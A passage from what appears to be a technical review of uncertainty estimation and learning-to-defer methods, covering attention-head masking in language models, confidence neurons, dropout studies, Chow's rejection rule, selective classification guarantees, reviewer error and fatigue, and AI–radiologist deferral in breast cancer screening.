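| Task | Error rate, confident half | After dropping the more fragile half | After dropping the higher-entropy half |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
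| CoQA | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

On BabiQA, the rule kept 250 of the 1,000 answers. Fourteen of those were wrong, compared with 23 when entropy was used to decide which answers to drop. The improvement is proportionally large, but it is a difference of only nine errors. There was no such gain on SQuAD. The comparison did not include the simplest alternative, which is to raise the probability cut-off until only a quarter of the answers remain.

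The rule also leaves three-quarters of the questions for someone else to answer. When Kim and colleagues trained a selector on single-run probability and entropy, adding the fragility score made no clear difference at 70%, 80% or 90% coverage. They explain that the score adds information mostly about confident answers, and that fitting a selector to all the answers averages this out. An organisation whose staff can review only one case in five would therefore have little reason to use the score in this form.

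### Answers from memory

On TriviaQA, head masking did no better than single-run probability with any of the four models, as the researchers had predicted. They checked whether the cause was a shortcut in their calculation, which kept only the 64 most probable tokens in each run and grouped the rest together. Keeping 256 tokens did not remove the deficit.

In another check, they asked Qwen3-4B the same SQuAD questions with and without the passage. With the passage, head masking scored 0.034 below single-run probability, a difference small enough to be chance. Without it, the gap was a statistically significant 0.054. The support is weaker than this difference in significance suggests, because the two gaps are similar and their margins of error overlap. Removing the passage also made most of the answers wrong, so the two conditions differed in more than the source of the answer.

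In a more direct experiment, the researchers took the 200 tokens with the highest mutual information in each task and switched off the heads that mattered most to each one. Switching off a single head changed the predicted token in 14% to 25% of cases, depending on the task. Among the 200 tokens with the lowest mutual information, at most 1% changed, even with 16 heads off. The score therefore measures dependence on particular heads, which explains why fragility and error do not always coincide.

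Switching off eight heads changed 63% of the fragile tokens on TriviaQA, compared with 25% to 43% on the other tasks, probably because a few heads retrieve the stored fact whether it is right or wrong. Switching them off would break retrieval in both cases, so it would reveal little about whether the fact was right.

### A model that masking barely changed, and the running cost

Head masking also failed in one case where the model was given a text. When Llama-2-7B answered BabiQA questions, masking hardly affected its predictions. Average mutual information was 0.002 for both right and wrong answers, whereas for Qwen3-8B it was 0.017 for right answers and 0.045 for wrong ones. Masking detected Llama-2-7B's errors with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.75 for single-run probability on the same answers.

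A model that resists masking is therefore not necessarily reliable. Users could notice the problem without labelled answers, because nearly all the scores would be close to zero. Kim and colleagues suggest checking for this before using the method, but they base the suggestion on one case, which they examined after seeing the results.

The 40 masked runs take less computation than 40 complete ones because the layers below the mask run only once. For Qwen3-4B, the program runs the first 22 of 36 layers once and the last 14 forty times, which takes about 16 times the computation of one complete run on the finished answer. The masked runs can process all the answer's tokens together, whereas sampling a new answer produces one token at a time.

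On CoQA, producing and scoring an answer took 6.4 seconds with head masking and 8.7 seconds with semantic entropy, which needs ten more answers. Producing the answer alone took 4.1 seconds. On SQuAD, whose texts are shorter, head masking was slower, at 2.5 seconds compared with 2.2. Head masking's results varied less when the researchers repeated the random part of the procedure five times, with a standard deviation in the prediction rejection ratio of 0.004, compared with 0.020 for semantic entropy. However, users must be able to run the model and alter its internal values, so they cannot use head masking on models that companies offer only through a website or programming interface.

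### Neurons that change confidence

Ablation can also change a model's probabilities without changing which answer it prefers. Some neurons in the last feed-forward layer, called confidence neurons or entropy neurons, have large weights but raise or lower the scores of all possible tokens by about the same amount. Adding the same number to every score does not change the softmax probabilities, so this shift by itself has little effect on them.

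Confidence neurons have an effect through layer normalisation, which divides a token's list of numbers by its standard deviation. A confidence neuron can increase this standard deviation, so the division shrinks the other numbers in the list. This narrows the gaps between the token scores without changing their order, much as a higher temperature does.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on GPT-2 Medium, an older language model. Replacing the output of any one of three confidence neurons with its average value made the model somewhat worse at predicting text. The same replacements had no effect in a version that the researchers had retrained to work without layer normalisation. That version was also more overconfident, with a calibration error of 3.4 percentage points compared with 1.9, although they suspect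 that the loss of these neurons' effect was only part of the cause.

This is a problem for any estimate that treats a change under ablation as doubt about the answer. Suppose one masked run gives three possible tokens scores of 2, 1 and 0, and another gives them 1, 0.5 and 0. The same token scores highest in both runs, but the mutual information is about 0.016 nats. That equals the average that Kim and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B on BabiQA. Masking attention heads does not switch off confidence neurons directly, but it can alter the values that reach them. The tests in which switching off one head changed the predicted token show that the fragility score reflects more than changes in confidence, but they do not show how much of the score comes from those changes.

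Other evidence suggests that, for factual questions, a model's answers and its confidence depend largely on the same layers. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on each model's last-layer activations to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They then switched off whole attention or feed-forward layers, one at a time. The layers whose removal most reduced accuracy also tended to be the ones that most changed the probe's estimate when removed. The match was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

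Changes in the probe typically explained only about a third of the variation in accuracy. Removing an entire layer can also leave a model unable to write coherent text, in which case almost everything changes at once. Both studies could be right, because confidence neurons adjust the final token probabilities, while the probe uses information about whether the model can answer the question.

### Dropout in attention or feed-forward layers

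Three studies from 2026 applied dropout to chosen parts of transformers. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) compared the two kinds of layer in 19 small models of at most 355 million weights each. They trained the models to judge whether a proposed answer to a SQuAD question was right, a task on which guessing would score 50%, and then made 100 passes with dropout on.

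| Dropout rate in attention layers | Dropout rate in feed-forward layers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 79.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 58.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 53.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 53.3% |

Heavy dropout in either place nearly destroyed the models' ability to do the task, and it did slightly more damage in the feed-forward layers. At such rates, a spread in the predictions is more a sign that dropout has damaged the model than that the answer is doubtful. Even the usual rate of 0.1 reduced the combined accuracy of one model specialised in question answering from 73.5% to 49.7% on this task and a second one, judging whether a continuation of an everyday scene was sensible.

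Caiado and Hahsler conclude that dropout harms memory much more than reasoning, because average accuracy on the reasoning task hardly changed. But that accuracy was between 48% and 51% in every setting, so the models showed no reasoning ability that dropout could reduce. They also did not test whether outputs that varied more across passes were more likely to be wrong.

*UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) uses dropout to alter attention while the model is running. It measures how much each word's initial list of numbers varies across passes, then weakens the attention scores of the more variable words, which spreads their attention more evenly over the sentence. On three language tasks, average calibration error fell from 10.7 to 9.6 percentage points, a better result than ordinary MC dropout. Temperature scaling still gave better calibration on data like the training set, with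 far less computation. The variation also may not measure uncertainty about meaning, because a word's initial numbers do not depend on the rest of the sentence and so cannot show that the sentence is ambiguous.

In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) used dropout only to train a probe. If a model gets nearly all the available questions right, a probe has few errors to learn from, so they added dropout to make the model fail on some easy questions. They trained the probe on the result and applied it to the unaltered model on hard questions.

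For Llama-3.1-8B on graduate-level science questions, this reduced the probe's Brier score from 0.494 to 0.227 with dropout in the attention layers and to 0.242 with dropout in the feed-forward layers. The choice of layer mattered much more when the probe had to predict success before the model answered. The score then fell from 0.719 to 0.267 with attention dropout but only to 0.550 with feed-forward dropout. Hager and colleagues suggest that noise in the attention layers enters earlier, so the rest of the model processes it normally and the result looks more like real uncertainty.

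The gain was in calibration. The model answered 24.7% of these questions correctly, and always stating a probability of 24.7% would have given a better Brier score, 0.186, though nobody could know the model's accuracy in advance. When the probe ran after the answer, dropout made the ranking of errors worse in this test. Attention dropout lowered the AUROC from 0.685 to 0.624, and feed-forward dropout lowered it to 0.590. Across all models and hard tests, attention dropout lowered the AUROC in six of twelve comparisons, so it offers little help in choosing which answers to send to a person.

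## Deciding what to defer when reviewers are few and make mistakes

An uncertainty estimate ranks answers, but the number a person should check depends on how harmful errors are, how much work reviews take, and whether the reviewer would do better than the model on those cases.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a system that can either answer or reject a case. Suppose a wrong answer costs $c_{\text{error}}$ and a review costs $c_{\text{review}}$. If the model's preferred class has probability $p_{\max}$, accepting its answer has an expected cost of $(1-p_{\max})\,c_{\text{error}}$. The system should defer when this is more than the cost of a review, which is the same as deferring when

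$$p_{\max} < 1 - \frac{c_{\text{review}}}{c_{\text{error}}}$$

If an error costs £500 and a review costs £20, the threshold is 96%. If a review costs £100, it is 80%.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. Chow showed that, with these, the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. Suppose a system defers every answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, and raising that limit to 12% makes it keep another 5% of all cases. Each of these has a 10% to 12% chance of being wrong, so errors rise by about 0.55% of all cases. Adding up such steps gives the total error rate without any labelled cases.

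Chow's rule assumes every review costs the same. If the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, we can add the expected cost of those mistakes to the price of each review. In the first example, the price becomes £20 + 0.1 × £500 = £70, and the threshold falls to 86%. This is correct only if the reviewer is equally likely to be wrong on every case.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

Many organisations cannot say what an error costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, let the user choose a maximum error rate instead. In selective classification, a model answers some cases and declines the rest, and the aim is to answer as many as possible within that limit. The method needs a trained network and a set of labelled cases that the network did not train on:

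1. Sort the labelled cases by the network's confidence.
2. Pick a threshold and count the errors among the cases above it.
3. Calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given that count.
4. If this upper limit is below the target, try a lower threshold to keep more cases. Otherwise, try a higher one.

If $n$ cases are above the threshold and $e$ of them are wrong, the upper limit is the value of $b$ that solves

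$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $e$ or fewer errors if the true error rate were $b$. The user chooses $\delta$, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, and the method divides it by the number of thresholds tried, $k$. For example, with one threshold, no errors in 300 cases and a $\delta$ of 5%, the upper limit is 1%.

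Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network that classified 93.5% of photographs correctly. They set the thresholds on about 5,000 photographs and tested them on another 5,000.

| Target error rate | Coverage | Error rate on the cases kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.61% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

Every test result was within its target, but the published guarantee looks too strong. For the 1% target, the method kept about 3,911 of the photographs used to set the threshold, and 31 of those were misclassified. With the chosen failure chance of 0.1%, the formula gives an upper limit of about 1.5% on the error rate, while the paper reports 0.99%.

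The method works with any confidence score, but the model keeps fewer cases when the score is poor. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the top softmax probability with the spread from MC dropout in the last layer. They did about equally well on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with softmax and more than 20% with dropout. The retinopathy referral curves had suggested the opposite.

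The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones and nobody tampers with them. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) showed in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* that an attacker can manipulate inputs to make a network more confident when it is wrong than when it is right, without changing its accuracy.

### When the reviewer is wrong too

A guarantee about the cases a model keeps does not cover the cases it defers to reviewers. Suppose a hospital's model errs on 100 of 1,000 cases, and 60 of those errors are among the 200 most uncertain cases. If the hospital sends those 200 to reviewers and accepts the model's answers on the other 800, 40 of the accepted answers are wrong.

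| Reviewers' error rate on the 200 | Reviewers' errors | Model's errors on the 800 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 30% | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 40% | 80 | 40 | 120 |

If reviewers are wrong on 30% of the cases they receive, the hospital has paid for 200 reviews without reducing errors, because the model was also wrong on 30% of those cases. As with the eye scans, the hospital could not detect this from the error rate on the kept cases, which is 5% in every row.

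Choosing more carefully which cases to defer can reduce errors even when the reviewers are no better than the model overall. Suppose the 200 cases consist of 100 blurred scans and 100 sharp scans of a rare condition. The model is wrong on 35 of the blurred scans and 25 of the rare-condition scans, while the reviewers would be wrong on 50 of the blurred scans and 10 of the rare-condition scans. Deferring all 200 leaves the total at 100 errors, including 40 on the other cases. Deferring only the rare-condition scans gives 40 + 35 + 10 = 85 errors with half the reviews. A threshold on the model's uncertainty would tend to defer the blurred scans first.

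### Training the rule on the reviewer's record

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, which trains the deferral rule on the reviewer's past answers as well as the model's. Their example is a model that recognises melanomas without pigment poorly. Chow's rule would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. The system should also defer more readily on illnesses the doctor knows well.

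Each training case needs an input, the correct answer and the reviewer's answer. If $s_i$ is 1 when the system defers case $i$ and 0 when it does not, the loss is

$$\sum_i \Big[(1-s_i)\,\ell_{\text{model},i} + s_i\,\ell_{\text{reviewer},i}\Big]$$

where each $\ell$ measures how wrong an answer is. The system therefore pays for whichever answer it uses. Madras and colleagues proved that if the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, this reduces to rejection at a fixed cost.

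A decision to defer, like a dropout mask, is either on or off, so it is difficult to train a network on this loss directly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced it with a smooth loss that works for any number of classes. They gave the network one extra output, for deferral, and applied softmax to the class scores and the deferral score together. If $q_y$ is the resulting probability of the correct class and $q_{\text{defer}}$ that of deferral, the loss for one case is

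$$-\log q_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[\text{reviewer right}]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}$$

The second term applies only to cases the reviewer got right, where the network can lower the loss by raising the probability of the correct class or of deferral. On the other cases, the network trains like an ordinary classifier.

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the minimum has a simple form. If class $k$ has a true probability of $p_k$ and the reviewer is right with probability $a$, the outputs are

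$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{1+a} \qquad\qquad q_{\text{defer}} = \frac{a}{1+a}$$

Suppose the two possible classes have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the reviewer is right 90% of the time on such cases. The outputs are 0.37 and 0.16 for the classes and 0.47 for deferral, so the system defers. It does so whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model. This version has no penalty for using a reviewer, but Mozannar and Sontag explain that one is easy to add. If reviewers have time for only some of the cases, the best ones to send are those where the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the model's by the most.

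A simpler approach is to train the classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when the reviewer will be right, and compare the two probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag accept that this also leads to the best rule in principle. Joint training should help most when the network is too small or has too little data to learn everything, because the network can then concentrate on the cases the reviewer gets wrong. This fits their experiments with a simulated reviewer who knew only some of the CIFAR-10 classes. With the full training set, joint training was about one percentage point more accurate on average. With 2,000 training images and a reviewer who knew five classes, joint training was 70.1% accurate and separate training was 62.3% accurate.

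### Tests with human image labels

Deferral looks easy when simulated reviewers have neatly divided knowledge. The CIFAR-10H dataset is a more realistic test because it has labels from about fifty people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. Mozannar and Sontag represented an average person by drawing one of these labels at random for each photograph. The drawn labels were correct for 95.2% of all photographs, 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses.

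They used half of the photographs to learn when the person makes mistakes and the other half for testing. The much larger CIFAR-10 training set had no record of the person's mistakes, so they trained a model to predict them and used its predictions instead. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Method | Accuracy of network and person | Coverage | Network's accuracy on kept cases | Person's accuracy on deferred cases |
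|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% | about 93% |
| Separate models, compared | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% | about 91% |
| Person alone | 95.2% | 0% | – | 95.2% |

Joint training beat the person working alone by about one point and halved the person's workload. The separate models did no better than the person. However, joint training deferred 48% of photographs and the separate models only 21%, so some of its advantage may come from the extra reviews. In both cases, the person did worse on the deferred photographs than on the full set, as expected if people and networks find some of the same images hard.

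The separate models already took account of the person's record, so that study did not compare its method with a plain confidence threshold. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*. They divided the CIFAR-10H labels into three groups and treated each as a reviewer. They added random errors outside each reviewer's best classes, which reduced the reviewers' accuracy to between 43% and 45%, and added noise to the photographs to make the network's task harder. The plain rule kept the network's answer if its confidence was at least 50% and otherwise chose a reviewer at random.

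The learned rule was right on 65.2% of the photographs and the threshold rule on 61.5%. The learned rule's average loss, which included a small penalty for each review, was also slightly lower, at 0.395 compared with 0.413. But it sent about 95% of the photographs to reviewers, while the threshold rule sent 55%. Its advantage came from its choice of reviewers, who were right about 68% of the time, compared with 40% for reviewers picked at random. The published figures imply that the network was right on about 88% of the photographs the threshold rule kept, so a system that kept those and chose reviewers well might have beaten both. The result is therefore better evidence for matching cases to reviewers than for replacing confidence thresholds.

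In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), a trained deferral rule consistently did better than a confidence threshold on altered versions of CIFAR-100 and a collection of medical images. The reviewers in those tests were other networks. With human reviewers, deferral does not always improve on having the reviewer decide every case. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) reports two chest X-ray tasks on which none of the methods compared made the person and model together more accurate than the person alone. The paper's own method deferred to the person on these tasks, which is sensible but saves no work.

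Adding reviewers can also harm training. If Mozannar and Sontag's loss gains one term for every reviewer who was right, a photograph that six of eight reviewers labelled correctly counts seven times as much as it would in ordinary training. Such photographs are usually easy, so training neglects the hard ones, where the choice to defer matters most. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, tested several losses on individual CIFAR-10H annotators. With an earlier loss meant to correct Mozannar and Sontag's, the classifier's accuracy fell from 89% with five annotators to 47% with twenty. The researchers' own design, which uses softmax only for the classes and gives each reviewer a separate yes-or-no output, kept accuracy at about 89% or higher.

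A reviewer's mistakes are less of a problem if they are predictable, because a system can correct them. For example, it can lower weather forecasts that are always too high. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) trained a system to correct numerical answers in this way while it learned whom to ask. On four test datasets, the system had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that used the answers unchanged.

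A more accurate system can still treat groups unequally. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, with a simulated reviewer who was right on 90% of tweets in any dialect. They measured how much more often harmless tweets were flagged if they were in African-American English. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 for the reviewer alone, but 45 for the two together when the system compared separate confidence estimates for each. Joint training did not significantly reduce the gap.

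### Reviewers with a backlog

All of these rules treat each case as if a reviewer were free to take it. If a threshold sends reviewers 20 cases an hour and they can finish 15, 40 cases will be waiting after eight hours. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the threshold depend on the backlog.

In their model, the system pays a fee for each review, a cost for each wrong answer it accepts, and a holding cost for every case that is still waiting at each step. With $b$ cases in the queue, the best rule is to defer when the model's chance of being right is below

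$$1 - \frac{M(b)}{c_{\text{error}}}$$

This is Chow's threshold with $M(b)$ as the cost of review. $M(b)$ includes the fee and the cost of all the extra waiting that one more case will cause. Suppose an error costs 10, a review costs 1 and waiting costs 0.1 per step, and reviewers finish a case in half of the steps. If no more cases are coming, deferring to an empty queue has an expected cost of 1.1, so the threshold is 89%. With nine cases already waiting, the expected cost is 2.9 and the threshold falls to 71%.

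The system also has to learn how often the model is right at each confidence level, but it gets the correct answer only for cases it defers. If the first few reviews make a confidence level look safe by chance, the system may stop deferring those cases and never correct the mistake. To avoid this, Saketos and colleagues use a cautious estimate of accuracy that starts at zero and rises as reviews come in, so the system defers more at first but still takes the queue into account.

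They tested the method on mathematical and medical questions with Qwen language models, using agreement between repeated answers as the confidence level. On 50,000 medical questions, adjusting for the queue did not help when reviewers finished every case before the next arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs close to the lowest achievable when reviewers were slower. The experiments assumed that reviewers were always right. Handling both problems together would require replacing the fixed cost of review with one that depends on the backlog and the reviewer's likely mistakes.

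### Reviewers whose accuracy changes

A reviewer's record may also be a poor guide to how they will do later the same day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They also found nine CIFAR-10H annotators who passed the dataset's attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of their sessions to the second.

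Mou and colleagues made the deferral output depend on time. One version learned a separate deferral rule for each of 50 steps in a session. Another used a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, to account for whether the reviewer's recent answers were right. They compared both with ordinary learning to defer, which applies one rule throughout.

| CIFAR-10H annotator | One rule throughout | Separate rule for each step | Recurrent network |
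|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

These figures are the combined accuracy of the network and a simulated annotator. The simulation followed each annotator's real accuracy over time but ignored which photographs that person found difficult. When Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' 200 actual answers instead, the recurrent network's gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

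Most of the improvement came from knowing the pattern in advance. Without feedback on recent answers, the recurrent network lost at most 0.36 points, because the annotators followed the same curve in testing as in training. Feedback helped more when the researchers added an unexpected drop in accuracy, but it contributed only about 0.6 points even when the drop was 15 points. An organisation with no record of how a reviewer's accuracy usually changes during the day should therefore expect a smaller benefit. Feedback is also hard to use in practice, because a system that has stopped deferring to a tired reviewer cannot detect when that person recovers.

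Dang and colleagues propose a method that learns while in use and allows for reviewers who come and go. Its feedback shows only whether the answer it chose was right, not what the other reviewers would have said. Under certain assumptions, they prove an upper bound on how much worse the method does per case than the best fixed rule. The bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes eight times as many cases. That may be too slow for a clinic with a few thousand patients a year.

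Deferring cases can itself make a reviewer less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates a reviewer whose accuracy rises during a warm-up period and then falls as the workload grows. Only deferred cases add to the fatigue, so sending an easy case early can make the reviewer worse on a hard one later. In Mou and colleagues' experiments, accuracy depends on the time rather than the workload, so deferring fewer cases would not prevent the decline. The fatigue simulation leaves out short-term recovery, such as after a break, and Mou and colleagues exaggerated the decline in their simulated radiologists to make the methods easier to tell apart.

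### How people judge deferred cases

Learning to defer uses answers that people gave on their own, but reviewers in a working system may know that the model was unsure and may also see its answer. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested how this information affects people judging images that a model had deferred. Telling people that the model had deferred improved their accuracy. Showing them the model's answer could make them less accurate, especially when the answer was wrong, and telling them that the model had deferred did not remove this harm.

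Being swayed by the model is most dangerous on deferred cases, where it makes more errors. In the 1,000-case example, the model is wrong on 30% of the deferred cases and 5% of the others. Suppose the reviewers would have been right on 54 of the 60 deferred cases that the model got wrong. If seeing its answer changes their minds on a third of those 54, they make 18 more errors. They may also correct some of their own mistakes when the model is right, but a hospital cannot assume that the two effects will cancel.

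The 2021 results seem to favor hiding the answer, but the paper warns that they may not apply to other datasets, uses or levels of expertise. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians used an AI system that gave predictions for some of a patient's possible conditions and withheld others. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Withholding predictions partly undid the harm that inaccurate advice did to treatment decisions, but it also made clinicians miss more conditions and leave more patients undertreated than when they worked without AI.

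The clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that they understood a withheld prediction was not an opinion. The effect appeared only in clinicians who had not used AI before, so practice might reduce it. A hospital that has measured its reviewers' accuracy only without AI, and not on deferred cases in the system they use, may think deferral is safer than it is.

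## Splitting mammograms between AI and radiologists

Breast cancer screening programmes record what their radiologists decided and which women turned out to have cancer. Researchers can use these records to estimate how accurate an AI system and the radiologists would have been together. The eye-scan referral curves could not show this. The CoDoC system learns from past cases when to rely on the AI and when to rely on clinicians. A Dutch system lets the AI decide only when the AI's estimated uncertainty is low.

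### Double reading, recall and interval cancers

In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (double reading). *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) describes the Dutch procedure, in which the two radiologists judge the images independently. If they disagree, one of them looks again and may ask a third to decide. A recall sends the woman to a hospital for further tests. In 2024 the Dutch programme screened 874,391 women, recalled 20,002 and found cancer in 6,303, so two-thirds of recalls were false alarms.

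Interval cancers are breast cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. The Netherlands has about 2,200 a year, roughly a quarter of all breast cancers in screened women. Some grow quickly between screenings and others never show on the images, but Gommers cites estimates that radiologists missed visible signs in 14% to 35% of interval cancers.

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls, and specificity is the share of healthy women it clears. Because cancer is rare, a one-percentage-point fall in specificity means about ten extra false alarms per 1,000 women, which is more than the number of cancers the Dutch programme finds per 1,000.

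### How CoDoC decides

Regulation or the manufacturer's restrictions often prevent hospitals from modifying the AI products they buy, so they cannot train the classifier and the deferral rule together. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) therefore leaves the AI unchanged and adds a small deferral model that receives only the AI's confidence score. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2023.

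The deferral model needs three facts about each past case: the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and whether the patient had the disease. It learns as follows:

1. Set a cut-off score above which the AI would recall the woman.
2. Choose a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for sensitivity, leaving $1-\lambda$ for specificity.
3. At each score, estimate how much deferring would improve the weighted total.
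4. Defer at the scores where the improvement is positive.

Below the cut-off, the AI would clear everyone. Deferring gains the cancers that clinicians would catch and adds the false alarms they would raise, so the advantage at score $z$ is

$$A(z) = \lambda\, f(z, \text{recalled} \mid \text{cancer}) - (1-\lambda)\, f(z, \text{recalled} \mid \text{healthy})$$

Above the cut-off, the AI would recall everyone. Deferring avoids some false alarms but loses the cancers that clinicians would miss:

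$$A(z) = (1-\lambda)\, f(z, \text{cleared} \mid \text{healthy}) - \lambda\, f(z, \text{cleared} \mid \text{cancer})$$

Here $f(z, \text{recalled} \mid \text{cancer})$ is the share of women with cancer who had a score near $z$ and whom the clinicians recalled. The other terms are defined the same way.

Suppose the past cases include 100 women with cancer and 10,000 without, and sensitivity and specificity are weighted equally. Among cases scoring just below the cut-off, clinicians recalled 5 women with cancer and 50 without. Deferring these cases would raise sensitivity by 5 percentage points and lower specificity by 0.5 points, so the system defers them to clinicians. Among cases with very low scores, clinicians recalled 100 women without cancer and caught no cancers, so the AI decides. As in other forms of learning to defer, the AI also decides cases with intermediate scores if clinicians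 did worse than the AI on them.

When there are few cancers to learn from, many thresholds fit the past cases equally well. CoDoC spreads each past case over nearby scores, which smooths the advantage into a curve that crosses zero at definite points. This gave almost the same results as searching for the best thresholds on large datasets, and better results on a small American one.

### CoDoC on British mammograms

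Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. The long follow-up counts cancers that grew after the screening, so every sensitivity figure looks low.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
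| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC with one radiologist, favouring specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC with one radiologist, favouring sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% | 0.34 |

The headline result is that CoDoC with double reading had 25% fewer false positives than double reading alone, at the same false-negative rate, and reduced clinicians' work by 66%. The 66% reflects the fall from 2.1 readings to 0.7. The 25% looks slightly too high, because in the 2022 version's detailed results, false positives fell from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women, a reduction of about a fifth.

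In the table, CoDoC with a single radiologist had specificity 0.4 percentage points higher than double reading but sensitivity 3.2 points lower, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. These results don't support the paper's claim that the combination is more accurate, with only 15% of one reader's workload. The study's statistical tests allowed a loss of up to five points before a result counted as inferior, which is a generous margin for a cancer test.

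### Other AI products and other countries

CoDoC also improved a different manufacturer's AI on mammograms from the United States, where a single radiologist normally reads each examination. Specificity rose from 84.5% for the radiologists alone to 90.9% with CoDoC, with 53% fewer readings. Both had a sensitivity of 96.7%, but the test set had only about 30 cancers, so each missed one.

Dvijotham and colleagues then applied the AI from the British test to a new American population, where it was less accurate. They left the AI unchanged and fitted the deferral rule to local cases. Depending on the setting, CoDoC caught 6.9 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologists or cleared 3.2 points more of the healthy women, with 55% fewer readings. Referral by uncertainty had failed on the Indian eye scans, but nobody had fitted that rule to Indian cases. The American result suggests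 that a hospital with local cases and known outcomes can recover some of the performance lost to distribution shift by adjusting the deferral rule.

The tuberculosis test shows when deferral can't help. It used chest X-rays of 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The X-ray determines who gets a more expensive laboratory sputum test. Three radiologists and five commercial AI products had read the X-rays independently.

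For three of the five products, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% without a significant loss of sensitivity, and a radiologist had to read about one X-ray in three or four. With the other two products, which were the most accurate, CoDoC raised specificity by 2.6 to 2.9 percentage points but lowered sensitivity by 1.0 to 1.3, and the researchers found no overall improvement over the AI alone.

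To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers tried one that could defer cases in up to ten separate score ranges, and fitted it directly to the test cases. This would invalidate an ordinary test, but here it shows the most that any rule based on the score could achieve. The two best products still gained almost nothing, because there were few scores at which these radiologists were right more often than the AI. A clinic can run the same check on its own records before it pays for reviews.

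### Letting the AI decide only when it is certain

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands described their hybrid system in *Radiology* in August 2025. The journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America, summarises it in *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The study used 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018.

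For each examination, the AI produces a malignancy score from 1 to 100 and an uncertainty estimate. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, two radiologists read the images as usual. Otherwise, the AI recalls or clears the woman on its own. The researchers set the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half. They looked for thresholds that sent the fewest examinations to radiologists without detecting fewer cancers or recalling more women.

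The AI first marks suspicious regions, then a second network estimates the probability that each one is malignant. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* compares eight uncertainty measures. Some use the distribution of results from MC dropout and others use the malignancy probability, taken from either the most suspicious region or all the regions. None of the measures covers the risk that the first step missed a region.

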